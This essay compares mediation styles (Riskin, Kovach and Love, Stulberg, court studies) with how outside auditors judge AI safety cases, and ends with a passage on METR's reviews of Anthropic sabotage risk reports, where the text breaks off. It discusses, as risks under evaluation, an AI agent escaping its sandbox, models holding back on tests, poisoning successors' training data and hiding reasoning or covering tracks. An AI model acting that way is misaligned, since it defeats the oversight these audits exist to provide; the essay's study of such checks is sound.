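# Facilitative and Evaluative Mediation as a Description of Third-Party Auditors of AI Safety Cases

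## Riskin's distinction and the checking of safety cases

Facilitative and evaluative mediation are two ways of helping people settle a dispute. A facilitative mediator helps the parties examine the matter and decide it themselves, without assessing it for them. An evaluative mediator gives an assessment, such as how strong a party's claim is or what a court would probably award. In 1994 Leonard Riskin, an American law professor, made the two terms the ends of one axis of a grid, which he set out in full in *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques* (1996). Mediators still use these terms in their debates.

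Developers of advanced AI now write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Outside organisations check some of them. These organisations call themselves reviewers, assessors or evaluators, but this section calls them all auditors. An auditor resembles a mediator in some ways, since both are outsiders who study somebody else's matter and usually have no power to decide it. It is an open question whether Riskin's terms describe what auditors do. The question matters because of two practical problems, which are whether an auditor can judge a safety case without telling the developer what to do, and how attaching legal consequences to the judgement affects that restraint.

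### The grid

Nearly everyone would accept, as Riskin put it, that in mediation an impartial third party helps others resolve a dispute or plan a transaction, but people agree on little beyond that. Riskin had studied mediation between farmers and their lenders and found two patterns of practice with very little in common. Riskin meant the grid to describe the whole range of practice without ruling any of it out.

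The 1996 article uses an invented dispute as its running example. Golden State, a savings and loan association, has a ten-year contract with Computec, a computer firm, for more than $1 million a year. After the first year, Computec sends an extra bill for about $30,000, mostly for seminars and meetings its staff attended. Golden State refuses to pay because the contract does not mention such costs. Computec replies that everyone in the industry pays them.

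The horizontal axis of the grid is the breadth of the problem. At the narrow end, the mediation concerns how much of the $30,000 Golden State will pay, and the discussion is about how a judge would rule. A somewhat broader mediation also covers business interests, such as whether the bank is unhappy with the fees or the service. A still broader one includes the executives' anger at one another. The broadest also considers people outside the dispute. For example, if unclear law is causing the same trouble for other companies, the two firms might work with their trade associations on a model contract clause.

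The vertical axis is the mediator's role. In this first version, evaluation covers a range of techniques, which Riskin listed from mildest to strongest for a narrow evaluative mediator. She may tell Computec that it would have trouble proving the industry custom it relies on. She may predict the result at trial. She may propose a figure, most gently by asking "Would you accept $12,000?", more firmly by naming a range of $10,000 to $15,000, and more firmly still by calling $12,000 a good offer. She may also tell Computec that it should take the $12,000, and if she has any power over the parties, she may threaten to use it.

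A narrow facilitative mediator raises the same issues through questions, asking the parties about the weaknesses of their case, the worst and most likely outcomes at trial, and how long a trial would take. Riskin gave three reasons why such mediators keep their opinions to themselves. An opinion can make the mediator appear less impartial, parties who expect the mediator to judge the merits will be less candid about their weak points, and the mediator may not know enough about the law, the technology or the trade to have a useful opinion. The two approaches rest on different assumptions. The evaluator assumes that the parties want guidance and that her training and experience qualify her to give it, while the facilitator assumes that the parties understand their own situation better than any outsider.

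Only one of Riskin's two axes came into common use. Charlie Irvine, a mediator, observed in Wolters Kluwer's *Has the evaluative label outlived its usefulness?* that colleagues had come to use "evaluative" as a mild reproach, while almost nobody described a mediator as narrow or broad. (Some hold that a mediator should never evaluate.) The narrow-broad axis matters for auditors because an auditor who checks one number in a safety case and an auditor who asks whether the developer chose the right number to measure may be equally evaluative yet do very different jobs.

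### The 2003 correction

The 1996 article already contained evidence of a fault in the vertical axis, because it described two mediators who did not fit easily at either the facilitative or the evaluative end. Gary Friedman, a divorce mediator, routinely told couples what a judge would probably decide, which is evaluation by any definition. But he then explained the principles behind the legal rules and encouraged the couple to find an arrangement that met their own sense of fairness. Riskin described this as evaluating in order to free the parties from the narrowing effect of the law. Frances Butler, who mediated custody disputes for a New Jersey court, asked questions, made proposals, and then asked the parents how to change them.

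Riskin conflated whether a mediator expresses a view with how hard the mediator pushes. He placed both on a single scale and treated pushing as the extreme form of having a view.

In 2003 Riskin published a revision, *Decisionmaking in Mediation*, which conceded that evaluating and facilitating are not opposites. A mediator can do both at the same time, and an evaluation can help the parties decide for themselves without directing them. Riskin proposed replacing the terms with "directive" and "elicitive". A directive mediator steers people toward a result, while an elicitive one draws views and choices out of them. The new terms describe the difference that had mattered all along, which is how much of the decision stays with the parties.

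Separating evaluating from directing shows combinations that the old axis hid. A mediator can evaluate without directing: "A court would probably award about $15,000, and what you do with that is up to you." A mediator can also direct without stating an opinion, by choosing which topics get discussed. Law professor John Lande's *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework* (Wolters Kluwer) gives the example of a mediator who asks one side more hard questions than the other, which Lande calls selective facilitation.

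Lande would go further than Riskin and drop the models altogether. Lande argues that each label groups several separate behaviours as if they all had the same effect, and cites a review of the empirical studies by an American Bar Association (ABA) task force, which found that particular interventions had no consistent effect. The effect of a mediator's opinion on a party depends on, among other things, whether a lawyer is advising that party, how confident the mediator sounds and when the opinion comes. Lande proposes instead that mediators choose single acts (asking, informing, assessing, advising, predicting, applying pressure) as the moment requires.

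Lande's objection is a good reason to be careful about calling an auditor as a whole facilitative or evaluative. An audit may contain thirty questions, a dozen judgements and two pieces of advice, so the terms describe individual statements better than the organisation that makes them. But the objection doesn't undermine Riskin's correction, which is what an auditor needs. If judging and directing are separate acts, there is at least no contradiction in an auditor judging without prescribing.

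### Questions that carry an answer

Reality-testing falls between asking and judging. The mediator probes whether a party's position would hold up against the facts or before an outside judge. Almost all mediators do this, including those who would never give an opinion.

Mediators offer evaluations because people in a dispute are bad at estimating their own chances. *Using Evaluations in Mediation*, by Dwight Golann and Marjorie Aaron, reports that when both sides state their chance of winning as a percentage, the two figures often add up to 150% or more. It also describes an experiment in which Harvard Law School students read identical files on a car accident. Those assigned to represent the victim put her chance of winning at 65% on average, and expected damages of $264,000 if she won. Those assigned to represent the insurer put her chance at 48% and the damages at $188,000. The role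 alone moved the estimates, which is a reason to have an outsider check any argument written by an interested party.

A mediator can do a good deal about this without offering an opinion. Keet, in *Informed Decision-making in Judicial Mediation and the Assessment of Litigation Risk* (2018), describes a method in which the lawyer breaks a claim into the elements a court would need to find proved, gives each uncertain one a probability, and multiplies the probabilities where they are independent. The lawyer then multiplies the result by the likely damages and subtracts the cost of getting to judgement, including strain and lost time. If a claimant has a 60% chance of proving liability, would then recover $100,000, and would spend the equivalent of $25,000 getting to judgement, the claim is worth about $35,000 today. A judge acting as mediator can prompt a party to work through these steps and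 leave every number to the party. Keet presents this as a way to reality-test while preserving the judge's impartiality and the parties' control of the outcome.

Riskin generally classed reality-testing questions as facilitative, but he conceded in a footnote to the 1996 article that a mediator can use a question to make an evaluative statement. Golann and Aaron show how gradually a question can become evaluative. "What are your thoughts on the causation issue?" is unlikely to upset anyone. "Do you think there's a problem on causation?" hints at an opinion. When the mediator asks "Don't you have a causation problem here?", the party hears a judgment. Tone and facial expression can have the same effect even when the words are neutral, so a mediator may believe that she is testing a party's case while the parties believe that she is judging it.

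Lande goes further, holding that any reality-testing question implies that the party's view is unrealistic. That seems a little too strong, since a mediator can ask about the worst outcome at trial without having any idea what it is. Still, the choice of what to test is never quite neutral. Keet quotes an Australian study in which every mediator thought reality-testing important, but they tested different things according to their own values. Some asked about the cost of a hearing, some about the plaintiff's legal rights, and others about the gap between what she said she needed and the offer she was ready to accept.

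Another ABA task force, on the quality of mediation, took no side in the dispute over evaluation. It grouped probing questions, proposals and outright opinions together as analytical techniques. It observed that many lawyers and their clients in civil cases expect these techniques but that many other users of mediation dislike them, and it warned mediators against using them wholesale without regard to what the participants want.

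The grammar of a sentence is therefore weak evidence of what its speaker is doing. A better test is whether the answer could change the questioner's mind, which would make the question an inquiry. If the questioner has already decided, the question is a politely worded finding, and the person who hears it will probably treat it as one.

### Whose standard

An assessment also needs a standard, and Golann and Aaron distinguish three that mediators use when they evaluate. Mediators usually predict what the judge, jury or arbitrator would decide. Some instead say how they themselves would decide. Golann and Aaron think this is irrelevant, because the mediator will not be the judge, and risky, because it makes the mediator the person who rejected the party's argument. Other mediators estimate what terms both sides would accept. This is fine if the parties have agreed to it, but Golann and Aaron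 consider it unethical to present such a figure as a prediction about the law.

Ellen Waldman built a whole scheme on this matter of standards. Waldman (1997), in *Identifying the Role of Social Norms in Mediation*, separates three roles by how the mediator treats social norms, meaning the laws and shared standards that bear on a dispute:

- In the norm-generating role, the mediator leaves the parties to supply the standards for their own agreement.
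- In the norm-educating role, the mediator tells them which standards apply but does not urge them to adopt any.
- In the norm-advocating role, the mediator tells them and also presses for the agreement to include those standards.

Irvine gives examples of these roles. If two neighbours agree that reasonable people turn their music off at ten, that can be the rule between them, and the mediator need not improve on it. Divorce is the typical setting for norm-educating, because a couple should know what the law provides even if they choose something else. Waldman found norm-advocating in bioethical, environmental, zoning and discrimination disputes, where a deal that breaks the standard is unacceptable even if the parties are happy with it.

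Waldman's scale measures whether a mediator holds the parties to outside standards, which Riskin's terms leave out. A mediator can be gentle and patient, ask open questions, and still refuse to endorse an agreement that breaches the building code. Irvine, on the Wolters Kluwer blog, gives the example of a dispute with a builder over a foundation. The customer and the builder can settle the price between themselves, but they have to look to industry or local authority standards to determine whether the foundation is safe.

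### What a safety case is

Operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and military aircraft wrote safety cases long before AI developers did, and the basic structure has carried over. A safety case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim states what is supposed to be true of a system in a particular use, for instance that an AI model cannot give a novice meaningful help in making a weapon. The evidence might be test results, records of past use, or an analysis of the system's design. The argument explains why the evidence, if sound, makes the claim believable.

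The argument is the part of a safety case that readers most easily skip. When a model fails every test of a dangerous skill, the results support the claim that it lacks the skill only if the tests resemble the real task, the testers tried hard enough to bring the skill out, and the model was not holding back. Specialists call a specific reason to doubt any of these steps a defeater.

The developer writes the safety case, since it has the system, the data and the staff. Its own reviewers may check the case first, and then an auditor may. The executives who decide whether to release the system rely on the result, as do customers who build on the system, officials where a law gives them a say, and members of the public, who bear some of the risk but will never read the document. Anthropic, a leading developer, publishes a form of safety case that it calls a risk report, which argues that its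 models pose a certain level of risk.

Auditing a safety case differs from mediation in who takes part. A mediator usually works with both sides of a dispute, and either side can refuse the deal, so leaving the choice to the parties gives it to all or nearly all of the people who have to live with it. An auditor works only with the developer, while most of the people with something to lose are absent. Leaving the choice to the developer therefore gives it to one interested party. Restraint looks like respect for the parties in mediation, but it may need a different defence in auditing.

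Another difference is that a mediator tests a litigant's position mostly against a prediction of how a court would rule, while an auditor can often compare a claim directly with the evidence, sometimes by arithmetic alone.

### Fifty trials without a success

A hypothetical developer wants to release an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. One danger is that the agent might escape the restricted environment it runs in. The developer claims that the agent escapes in fewer than 1% of attempts. Its evidence is 50 independent trials with no escapes. The developer argues that zero out of 50 is 0%, which is less than 1%.

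To check this, let *p* be the true success rate. The chance of seeing no success in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An agent right at the 1% limit would show no success in 50 trials, and so pass the test, about 60% of the time (0.99^50). An agent with a true rate of 2%, double the limit, would still pass more than a third of the time.

By convention, a clean run is surprising if its probability is below 5%. The probability of 50 clean trials is (1 − *p*)^50, where *p* is the rate at which the agent breaks out. Setting this to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%, which is the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate. The trials give good grounds for ruling out rates above 5.8% but much weaker grounds for ruling out lower ones. The bound is not an estimate of how often the agent breaks out, and the true rate may well be zero.

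To bring the bound down to 1%, the developer needs the smallest *n* for which 0.99^*n* is no more than 0.05. Dividing the logarithm of 0.05 by the logarithm of 0.99 gives 298.1, so the developer needs 299 trials, all without a success. A test planned to allow one success would need 473 trials.

An auditor who has done this sum can respond in at least four ways.

| Form | What the auditor might say | What it leaves to the developer |
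|---|---|---|
| Question | "Which success rates could produce 50 trials with no successes?" | Working out the problem and deciding what to do about it |
| Finding | "The trials do not support the claim. At 95% confidence they rule out only rates above about 5.8%." | Deciding what to do about it |
| Recommendation | "Run another 249 trials, or change the claim to 'below 6%'." | Accepting or refusing the advice |
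| Prescription | "Do not release the agent until it has gone 299 trials without a success, or pay a penalty." | Complying or paying |

The question is a form of reality-testing, and it is not neutral because this auditor already knows the answer. "How did you settle on 50 trials?" would be closer to the elicitive end. The finding is plainly evaluative but not directive, since a developer that accepts it can run more trials, weaken the claim, add another kind of evidence, postpone the release, or go ahead and admit the uncertainty. The finding also does not imply that the claim is false, because unsupported claims are sometimes true.

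A finding is closer to a recommendation than it looks in the table. An auditor who writes that 299 clean trials would be enough to support the claim is stating a mathematical fact, but the developer will take it as a suggestion. It becomes a recommendation only if the auditor favours one response over the others. Moving from recommendation to prescription is a larger step because it requires power, which has to come from a law, a regulator or a contract and not from the auditor's opinion.

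The example uses two standards, the 95% confidence level and the 1% break-out rate. The 95% is a convention. An auditor who accepted 90% would ask for 230 clean trials, and one who wanted 99% would ask for 459. In Waldman's terms, an auditor might ask the developer what level of confidence the decision requires, mention that 95% is customary, or refuse to call the claim supported at anything less. The 1% came from the developer. If users will run the agent in situations that give it 100 independent chances to break out, a 1% rate means a 63% chance of at least one success. An auditor who points this out has moved along Riskin's forgotten axis, from asking whether the evidence supports the claim to asking whether the agent would be safe enough even if the claim were true.

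### Four questions for reading the cases

The same four questions can be put to any audit, whether the subject is an AI model, an aircraft or a factory.

1. Does the auditor ask or state? A record of open questions suggests facilitation, and a written judgement is evaluation. Leading questions need a closer look, since the auditor may have reached the judgement before asking.

2. Whose standard does the auditor use? It may be the developer's own threshold, a professional convention, a legal rule or the auditor's personal view. An auditor who holds a developer to the developer's own 1% is doing something milder than one who says that 1% is too high.

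3. Does the auditor suggest action or require it? The test is what happens if the developer declines. If nothing happens, the auditor has made a recommendation, however stern the wording.

4. Who receives the finding, and what follows from it? The sentence "the trials do not support the claim" is private advice when it goes only to the developer's safety team. Published, it puts the developer's reputation at stake. If it goes to a regulator whose rules forbid release without a supported claim, the same sentence can stop the release, although the auditor has prescribed nothing.

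## What happened when mediators gave opinions or reported to a court

A mediator's opinion is usually confidential, and the parties may ignore it. Some scholars still hold that mediators should not give one. In California custody cases, however, some county courts let the mediator recommend orders to the judge. Both positions are relevant to auditors, because an auditor's finding can start as private advice and later reach a regulator.

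### The objection to evaluative mediation

The best-known attack on Riskin's grid came from two American law professors, Kovach and Love (1996), in *"Evaluative" Mediation Is An Oxymoron*. The paper opens with the general counsel of a shipping company, who travelled from New York to Florida for a compulsory mediation with a union and wanted to settle. The court-appointed mediator, a federal magistrate, told the company in front of the union that it had no chance of winning on appeal. The union's representatives then would not shift their position any further, and the general counsel left in disgust. The company fought on for several years, spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on lawyers, and won at trial and on appeal.

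Kovach and Love argue that the roles of evaluator and mediator conflict. A mediator gets each side to say what it needs, looks for interests they share and helps them invent terms. She can do this only while both sides regard her as neutral, and an assessment of the merits always favours one side. Parties who expect an assessment also argue their case to the mediator, as they would to a judge, when they should be talking to each other.

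Evaluation can also harden positions. A party who hears that it is winning has less reason to offer anything, and a party who hears that it is losing may walk out. The shipping case illustrates both, but it is a single anecdote in which the magistrate made two mistakes, misjudging the company's chances and giving that assessment in a joint session. The same warning given to the company alone would have been just as wrong but would not have encouraged the union to hold out.

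For auditors, the most important part of the objection concerns protection against a bad evaluation. Legal standards and ethical rules govern how judges and arbitrators reach a decision, but mediators who evaluate have no equivalent. Love and Kovach (2000), in *ADR*, added that mediators often meet each side alone and seldom apply rules of evidence. A mediator who then gives an opinion may rely on something that one side told her in private and the other never had a chance to answer. Arbitrators generally may not discuss a case with one side alone, even when their award is not binding. An evaluator also needs expertise in the subject, and someone must be accountable for the evaluator's errors.

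Love and Kovach granted, as they had in *Mapping Mediation* (1998), that parties often want an expert's opinion and that a neutral who offers both mediation and evaluation can be useful. They asked only that such a neutral call the service "mediation plus neutral evaluation", or something similar, and adopt the safeguards that go with judging. Lawyers would then know that an opinion was coming and could decide what to reveal. Love and Cooley's *The Intersection of Evaluation by Mediators and Informed Consent* (2005) discusses what warnings the parties should get before a mediator gives an opinion and what standard of care she owes them in giving it.

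Love and Kovach still had to distinguish helping people think from judging. They allowed reality-testing, and suggested looking at whether the mediator meant to get the parties to assess the matter themselves or to influence the outcome with her own view, and whether she supplied information or her analysis of it. In one of their examples, a father wants his son to live with him three days a week during the school term, which would mean a 90-minute bus ride each way. The mediator may ask the father whether he has considered how three hours a day on a bus would affect the boy, but she may not tell him that it would be psychologically damaging.

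Love and Kovach admitted that there is a grey area, and the bus question is probably in it, since any father would see that it implies an opinion. But the question rests on the length of the ride, which the father can check, while the statement rests on the mediator's knowledge of child psychology, which he can't check and she may not have. Auditors' comments differ in the same way. A developer can verify that 50 clean trials are compatible with a 5% break-out rate. It has much less to check if an auditor says that the test environment seemed unrealistic without explaining what was unrealistic.

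### Riskin's answer and Stulberg's criticism

Riskin answered the complaint about names in the 1996 article by arguing that "usage determines meaning": many people whom everyone recognised as mediators were already giving evaluations, and it was too late for commentators to tell them that they were doing something else. Kovach and Love had pointed to the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators*, which make the parties' self-determination central and, on their reading, prohibit a mediator from giving professional advice. Riskin read the same standards as a compromise between drafters who disagreed.

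The way people use a word may determine its meaning, but it can't show whether a practice is any good. Joseph Stulberg, another law professor, argued in *Facilitative Versus Evaluative Mediator Orientations* (1997) that if the grid admits whatever mediators do, nobody can criticise a mediator except for failing at her own aim. By that measure, a mediator who bullies the parties into a settlement has done well. Letting customers pick the style they like doesn't help, because the choice isn't fully theirs. If a court orders two parties into mediation, and one wants an evaluator while the other wants a facilitator, the mediator has to choose.

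Stulberg also thought that the grid made facilitators look useless. Riskin had said that facilitators might know too little to give an opinion and were less likely to read the documents. Stulberg replied that the people who know the most about a subject ask the best questions about it. If a parent and a school district disagree about a disabled child's education plan, the mediator needs to know which options the law allows, but she can still decline to predict who would win.

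Stulberg also thought it was a mistake to judge an idea by its source, as the grid does when it classes a party's proposal as facilitative and a mediator's as evaluative. He argued that people freely adopt other people's ideas without losing autonomy, so a mediator can suggest terms, challenge a proposal as unworkable or press a party to reconsider, and still leave the decision to the parties. Stulberg agreed with Kovach and Love that evaluation as the grid portrays it has no place in mediation. He disagreed with Riskin partly over how much a facilitator may do before becoming an evaluator.

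Riskin's 2003 revision conceded part of this point by separating having a view from pushing it. Riskin explained that he had meant "evaluate" to cover predictive, judgmental and directive acts that tend to steer the parties toward an outcome. The revision changed the vocabulary but still treated evaluators as mediators. Love's *The Top Ten Reasons Why Mediators Should Not Evaluate* (1997) had already hinted at the same distinction by opposing advice and opinions "particularly where the mediator presses parties" to accept them.

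Some evidence supports the revision. Goldfien and Robbennolt (2007), in *What if the Lawyers Have Their Way?*, studied how people's ways of handling conflict relate to the kind of mediator they prefer. They found support for treating facilitation and evaluation as real and separate constructs, but not as opposite ends of one scale, so someone can value both in the same mediator.

### What researchers counted

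In *Court-Connected Mediation in General Civil Cases*, Wissler (2002) studied what mediators did and which outcomes were associated with it, using questionnaires from mediators, parties and lawyers in 1,730 cases that nine Ohio courts sent to mediation between 1992 and 2000. Five of the courts ran a pilot programme with salaried mediators. The other four held a "Settlement Week" once or twice a year, with volunteer lawyers as mediators, most of whom had less than seven hours of training.

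The table gives the mediators' own reports of what they did. A correlation of 0 means no relationship with settlement, and a correlation of 0.1 is conventionally considered small.

| What the mediator did | Share of cases | Correlation with settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Helped the parties evaluate the merits (pilot courts) | 89% | 0.058, not statistically significant |
| Suggested possible settlement options | 69% | 0.042, not statistically significant |
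| Helped the parties work out what the case was worth | 66% | 0.172 |
| Kept their views of the case to themselves | 40% | −0.087 |
| Evaluated the merits for the parties (pilot courts) | 31% | 0.087 |
| Recommended a particular settlement | 28% | 0.204 |

On average, cases in which the mediator evaluated the merits settled slightly more often, whereas Kovach and Love would expect evaluation to shut negotiations down. When the mediator recommended a settlement, the settlement rate was more than fifteen percentage points higher. That doesn't prove that recommendations cause settlements, because a mediator may be more willing to name a figure when she sees that the parties are already close. How far apart they were at the start mattered more than anything the mediator did (a correlation of 0.334). Wissler also cites a study of four other courts, in which evaluation was associated with more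 settlements in one court, fewer in another and no difference in the remaining two.

Across the nine courts, 72% of parties called the process very fair and 89% thought the mediator was neutral. Only the pilot courts asked about pressure from the mediator to accept a settlement, and 80% of parties there said they had felt none. Those who did feel pressure tended to rate the process as less fair. Most parties therefore saw the mediator as neutral in programmes where evaluation was common, but the figures combine sessions with and without an evaluation, so they can't show that mediators remain neutral when they evaluate.

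The questionnaires also show that evaluation is hard to count. The Settlement Week courts asked mediators only whether they had evaluated the merits, and the mediators said yes in 71% of cases. The pilot courts asked separately about evaluating the merits for the parties and helping the parties evaluate them, and the first applied in only 31% of cases. Parties and lawyers sometimes disagreed with the mediator about what had happened in the same session. Wissler suggests that some mediators behaved differently in private with each side, so that one answer about the whole session matched neither side's experience. Another possible reason is that some parties took a mediator's question as an opinion on the merits.

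The mediators' styles varied widely. One mediator in the pilot evaluated the dispute and recommended a settlement in 88% of cases, while another did so in fewer than 3%.

The American Bar Association task force whose review Lande cited reported in 2017 and drew on a wider range of research. In presenting its work, Wissler counted 47 studies, 39 on mediation and eight on other processes or combinations. The task force found no consistent effects, but it did see a trade-off in offering opinions and recommending terms, which could raise settlement rates and please the lawyers but also harm the disputants' relationship and their view of the process. Drawing out the disputants' own solutions was more likely to help on both counts.

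Researchers for the Maryland judiciary observed mediations of civil cases on the day of trial and coded the mediator's behaviour as it happened. They also questioned the participants before the mediation, just after it and some months later. When mediators drew solutions out of the participants, the parties were more likely to reach agreement and less likely to return to court within a year to enforce it. When mediators offered their own opinions and solutions, the researchers found no clear effect on the day, but months later those participants were less likely to say that the outcome was working. The study was observational, and mediators may offer more opinions in cases that are going badly.

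These results apply only partly to auditors. The researchers measured settlement, satisfaction and the state of relationships, because those are the aims of mediation. They generally did not check whether the mediator's opinion was correct, which would be the first thing to check about an auditor's opinion.

### When the mediator reports to the judge

In Wissler's nine courts, the mediators told the judge whether a case had settled but nothing about what anyone had said. The Uniform Mediation Act, a model statute that the American uniform law commissioners completed in 2001 for states to adopt, makes this practice a rule. Section 7 forbids a mediator to make a "report, assessment, evaluation, recommendation, finding, or other communication" about the mediation to a court, agency or other authority that may rule on the dispute. The mediator may disclose whether the mediation took place, whether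 it has ended, whether the parties settled and who attended. Narrow exceptions allow, for example, reporting abuse or neglect to a protective agency. If a mediator breaks the rule, the court must not consider what she told it.

The rule bars a "finding" or "assessment" as well as a "recommendation", so a mediator who told the judge only that the plaintiff's evidence was weak, and proposed nothing, would still break it. The distinction between judging and prescribing justifies evaluation inside the mediation room, but it does not justify giving an evaluation to somebody who can decide the case.

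California has not adopted the Act. Its law requires parents who disagree about custody or visits to go to mediation before a judge hears the matter. Since the early 1980s, it has let each county's court decide whether the mediator may then recommend an outcome. San Mateo County's court chose to have mediators recommend an order to the judge, without giving reasons, if the parents failed to agree. The parents could not cross-examine the mediator. One father was willing to mediate but asked the court to bar any recommendation unless he could question the mediator about it, and the trial court refused.

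In *McLaughlin v. Superior Court* (1983), the California Court of Appeal held that this policy violated due process. A court could receive the mediator's recommendation only if the parents had the right to call her as a witness and cross-examine her, unless they waived that right. A county could still keep its mediation confidential if its mediators made no recommendations. The ruling gave parents some protection against a mistaken evaluation, thirteen years before Kovach and Love complained that parties had no such protection.

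Section 3183 of California's Family Code adds further safeguards. Where local rules allow the mediator to make a recommendation, the mediator must give it in writing to the parents and their lawyers before the hearing, and the judge must ask whether they received it. Since 2012, these courts have also had to call the process "child custody recommending counseling" and the mediator a "child custody recommending counselor". This is close to the accurate labelling that Kovach and Love wanted, although the counselors still count as mediators under the Code.

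In the terms used for auditors, a recommending counselor recommends and does not prescribe, because the judge decides and may reject her recommendation. But a parent who turns down her idea is in a worse position than one who turns down a confidential mediator's, because the judge will have read the counselor's recommendation by the time of the hearing.

Parents could become less candid when a mediator can make recommendations to the court. If mediation is confidential, the father with the long bus ride can admit that he hadn't thought about the three hours, and the parents can look for another arrangement. In a county where the mediator makes recommendations, the same admission may be used to support one against him, so a prudent father will claim that he had considered the ride carefully. The mediator asks the same question in both counties and has no power to give orders in either. Developers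 would have a similar reason to be guarded with an auditor whose findings go to a regulator.

### An audit has only one party in the room

Mediators can manage without the power to prescribe an outcome because the parties have a dispute with each other, the parties can refuse any deal, what the parties say stays private, and an agreement counts as success. An audit of a safety case lacks some of these conditions and only partly meets others.

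Kovach and Love think that evaluation destroys a mediator's neutrality, because saying that one side's case is weak helps the other side. This objection is much weaker for auditors, since an auditor who finds a claim unsupported isn't helping an opposing party. The auditor needs to be independent of the developer, which may be paying for the audit and deciding what the auditor gets to see.

The objection about private evidence is stronger for auditors. Love and Kovach worried about a mediator who forms an opinion from what one side told her in private. An auditor may hear from nobody except the developer. The public is not there to point out that the developer's account is incomplete, so the auditor has to do some of that work by asking for evidence the developer did not volunteer and looking for defeaters the developer does not want to find.

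A settlement gets much of its authority from both sides' freedom to refuse it. A developer may consent to an audit and be free to reject the auditor's advice, but it cannot consent on behalf of people outside the company. Stulberg's point about customers choosing a mediator's style also applies to audits. Goldfien and Robbennolt were interested in lawyers because lawyers buy mediation and so help shape how mediators practise. If developers buy audits, they could shape auditing in the same way, and they might prefer an auditor who only asks questions and never publishes a judgement.

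Auditors, like mediators, need people to speak candidly, because the staff who built a test usually know best where it is weak. But a mediation can succeed without outsiders learning what happened, while an audit has to help people decide whether to rely on the safety case. An auditor who could report only what the Uniform Mediation Act normally allows would tell them that an audit took place, that it ended and who attended, which wouldn't help them decide. A workable arrangement would probably keep the underlying material confidential (model details, security weaknesses, the names of staff) and release the finding with enough of its reasons for others to judge it.

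The California cases suggest that if an auditor's finding will reach somebody with power over a release, the developer should see it first, learn the reasons and have a chance to contest them. This protects the developer against the auditor's mistakes. It doesn't require giving the developer a veto, just as parents have no veto over a mediator's custody recommendation.

The comparison between mediators and auditors is weakest when it treats agreement as the goal. If Golden State and Computec settle their $30,000 dispute at $12,000, the mediation has worked, even if a court would have awarded $15,000. But if an auditor and a developer agree that 50 clean trials show a break-out rate below 1%, they are both wrong. Their agreement is worth something only if the evidence would have led a competent outsider to the same conclusion. The share of audits that end in agreement would therefore be a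 poor measure of auditors, and a very high share might be cause for concern.

Stulberg thought the grid could not provide a standard for criticising practitioners that was independent of their own aims. An audit has such a standard, because its finding can be true or false. An auditor who is courteous, draws out the developer's views and wins its confidence has still done the job badly if the finding is false.

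### Reasoning together about an argument

Auditors may still have something to learn from facilitators. A safety case is an argument, and an auditor and a developer can examine it together without bargaining over its conclusion. The developer usually knows the system better than any outsider, and Riskin's facilitators left the thinking to the parties for a similar reason. An auditor who asks "What would you expect to see in these trials if the agent were holding back?" may learn something that no document contains, and the developer may realize while answering that it never looked for those signs.

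Stulberg's well-informed facilitator is a good model for an auditor. She prepares, challenges weak proposals and offers her own ideas, but the parties remain free to find better ones. An auditor can likewise suggest that a claim rests on an unstated assumption and invite the developer to defend, restate or drop the claim. The Maryland results give a modest reason to expect that people stand by solutions they worked out themselves, although AI engineers may behave differently from parties to a civil case.

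Talking about interests can also help. Love and Kovach describe a workers' compensation dispute in which the insurer demanded that an injured woman see its chosen doctor. She explained that she could not travel that far and did not trust the doctor, and the insurer explained that it only wanted a credible report. They could then look for a doctor who suited both instead of arguing about who was entitled to what. Suppose an auditor demands every transcript from a test, and the developer refuses because some contain security details. The auditor's real concern may be that the developer hand-picked the transcripts it showed. Reading a random sample on the developer's premises might satisfy both.

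However, the auditor cannot bargain over the conclusion. If the evidence is still insufficient when the joint work ends, the auditor has to say so, even if the developer disagrees. A mediator in the same position can end the process by reporting that the parties did not agree.

In joint work, an auditor who has helped repair an argument may end up judging that repair. Mediators seldom face this risk because they do not have to certify that a settlement they suggested was correct. Auditors can reduce the risk by recording what they proposed, or by having a colleague who took no part in the discussions make the finding.

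## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, 2025 and 2026

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Since October 2025 it has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The longer reviews have appendices listing what METR asked for, what Anthropic sent and what changed as a result. Mediators seldom leave such a record, because mediation is confidential. METR's appendices let outsiders see where it asked questions, where it made judgements, and how much Anthropic's answers changed its judgement.

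METR declined to be called an auditor in a 2024 statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. Some people had taken its tests of early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for audits, but METR described them as informal pilots or research collaborations. It had worked under nondisclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected its results to inform a release. Its access was also too limited for an audit. The GPT-4 testers, for instance, could not train the model further to bring out hidden abilities and never had the version that OpenAI finally released.

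The reviews of the risk reports met some of these objections. METR read confidential drafts, questioned Anthropic's staff and published its conclusions. But its first three reviews, which covered Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.6, came out after Anthropic had released those models, so they could not have informed the releases either.

### How METR rates a claim

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives each main claim three ratings. "Adequacy of information" covers whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly or left gaps it could easily have filled. "Analytical rigor" covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether Anthropic is no more confident than its evidence allows. The third rating is METR's own agreement with the claim, based on the report's evidence and anything else METR knows.

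METR also grades its objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim, or part of one, but METR still thinks the key conclusion holds. A critical issue probably affects the key conclusion.

These are plainly evaluations, and METR doesn't use any of them to tell Anthropic what to do. But the grades measure how much an objection threatens the conclusion, not how badly it damages the argument. For example, if METR had good reasons of its own to believe that the break-out rate was below 1%, it could fault the developer for inferring this from 50 clean trials and still agree with the claim. The flaw would count as significant rather than critical, even though a reader with no other evidence would have no reason to accept the claim. METR faced almost exactly this situation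 in 2026.

### The first review

Anthropic's summer 2025 report was about sabotage, which it defined as a model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this might happen with Opus 4 and 4.1, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or leaving hidden weaknesses in computer code. It also made three general claims about Opus 4:

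- It is unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that require more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
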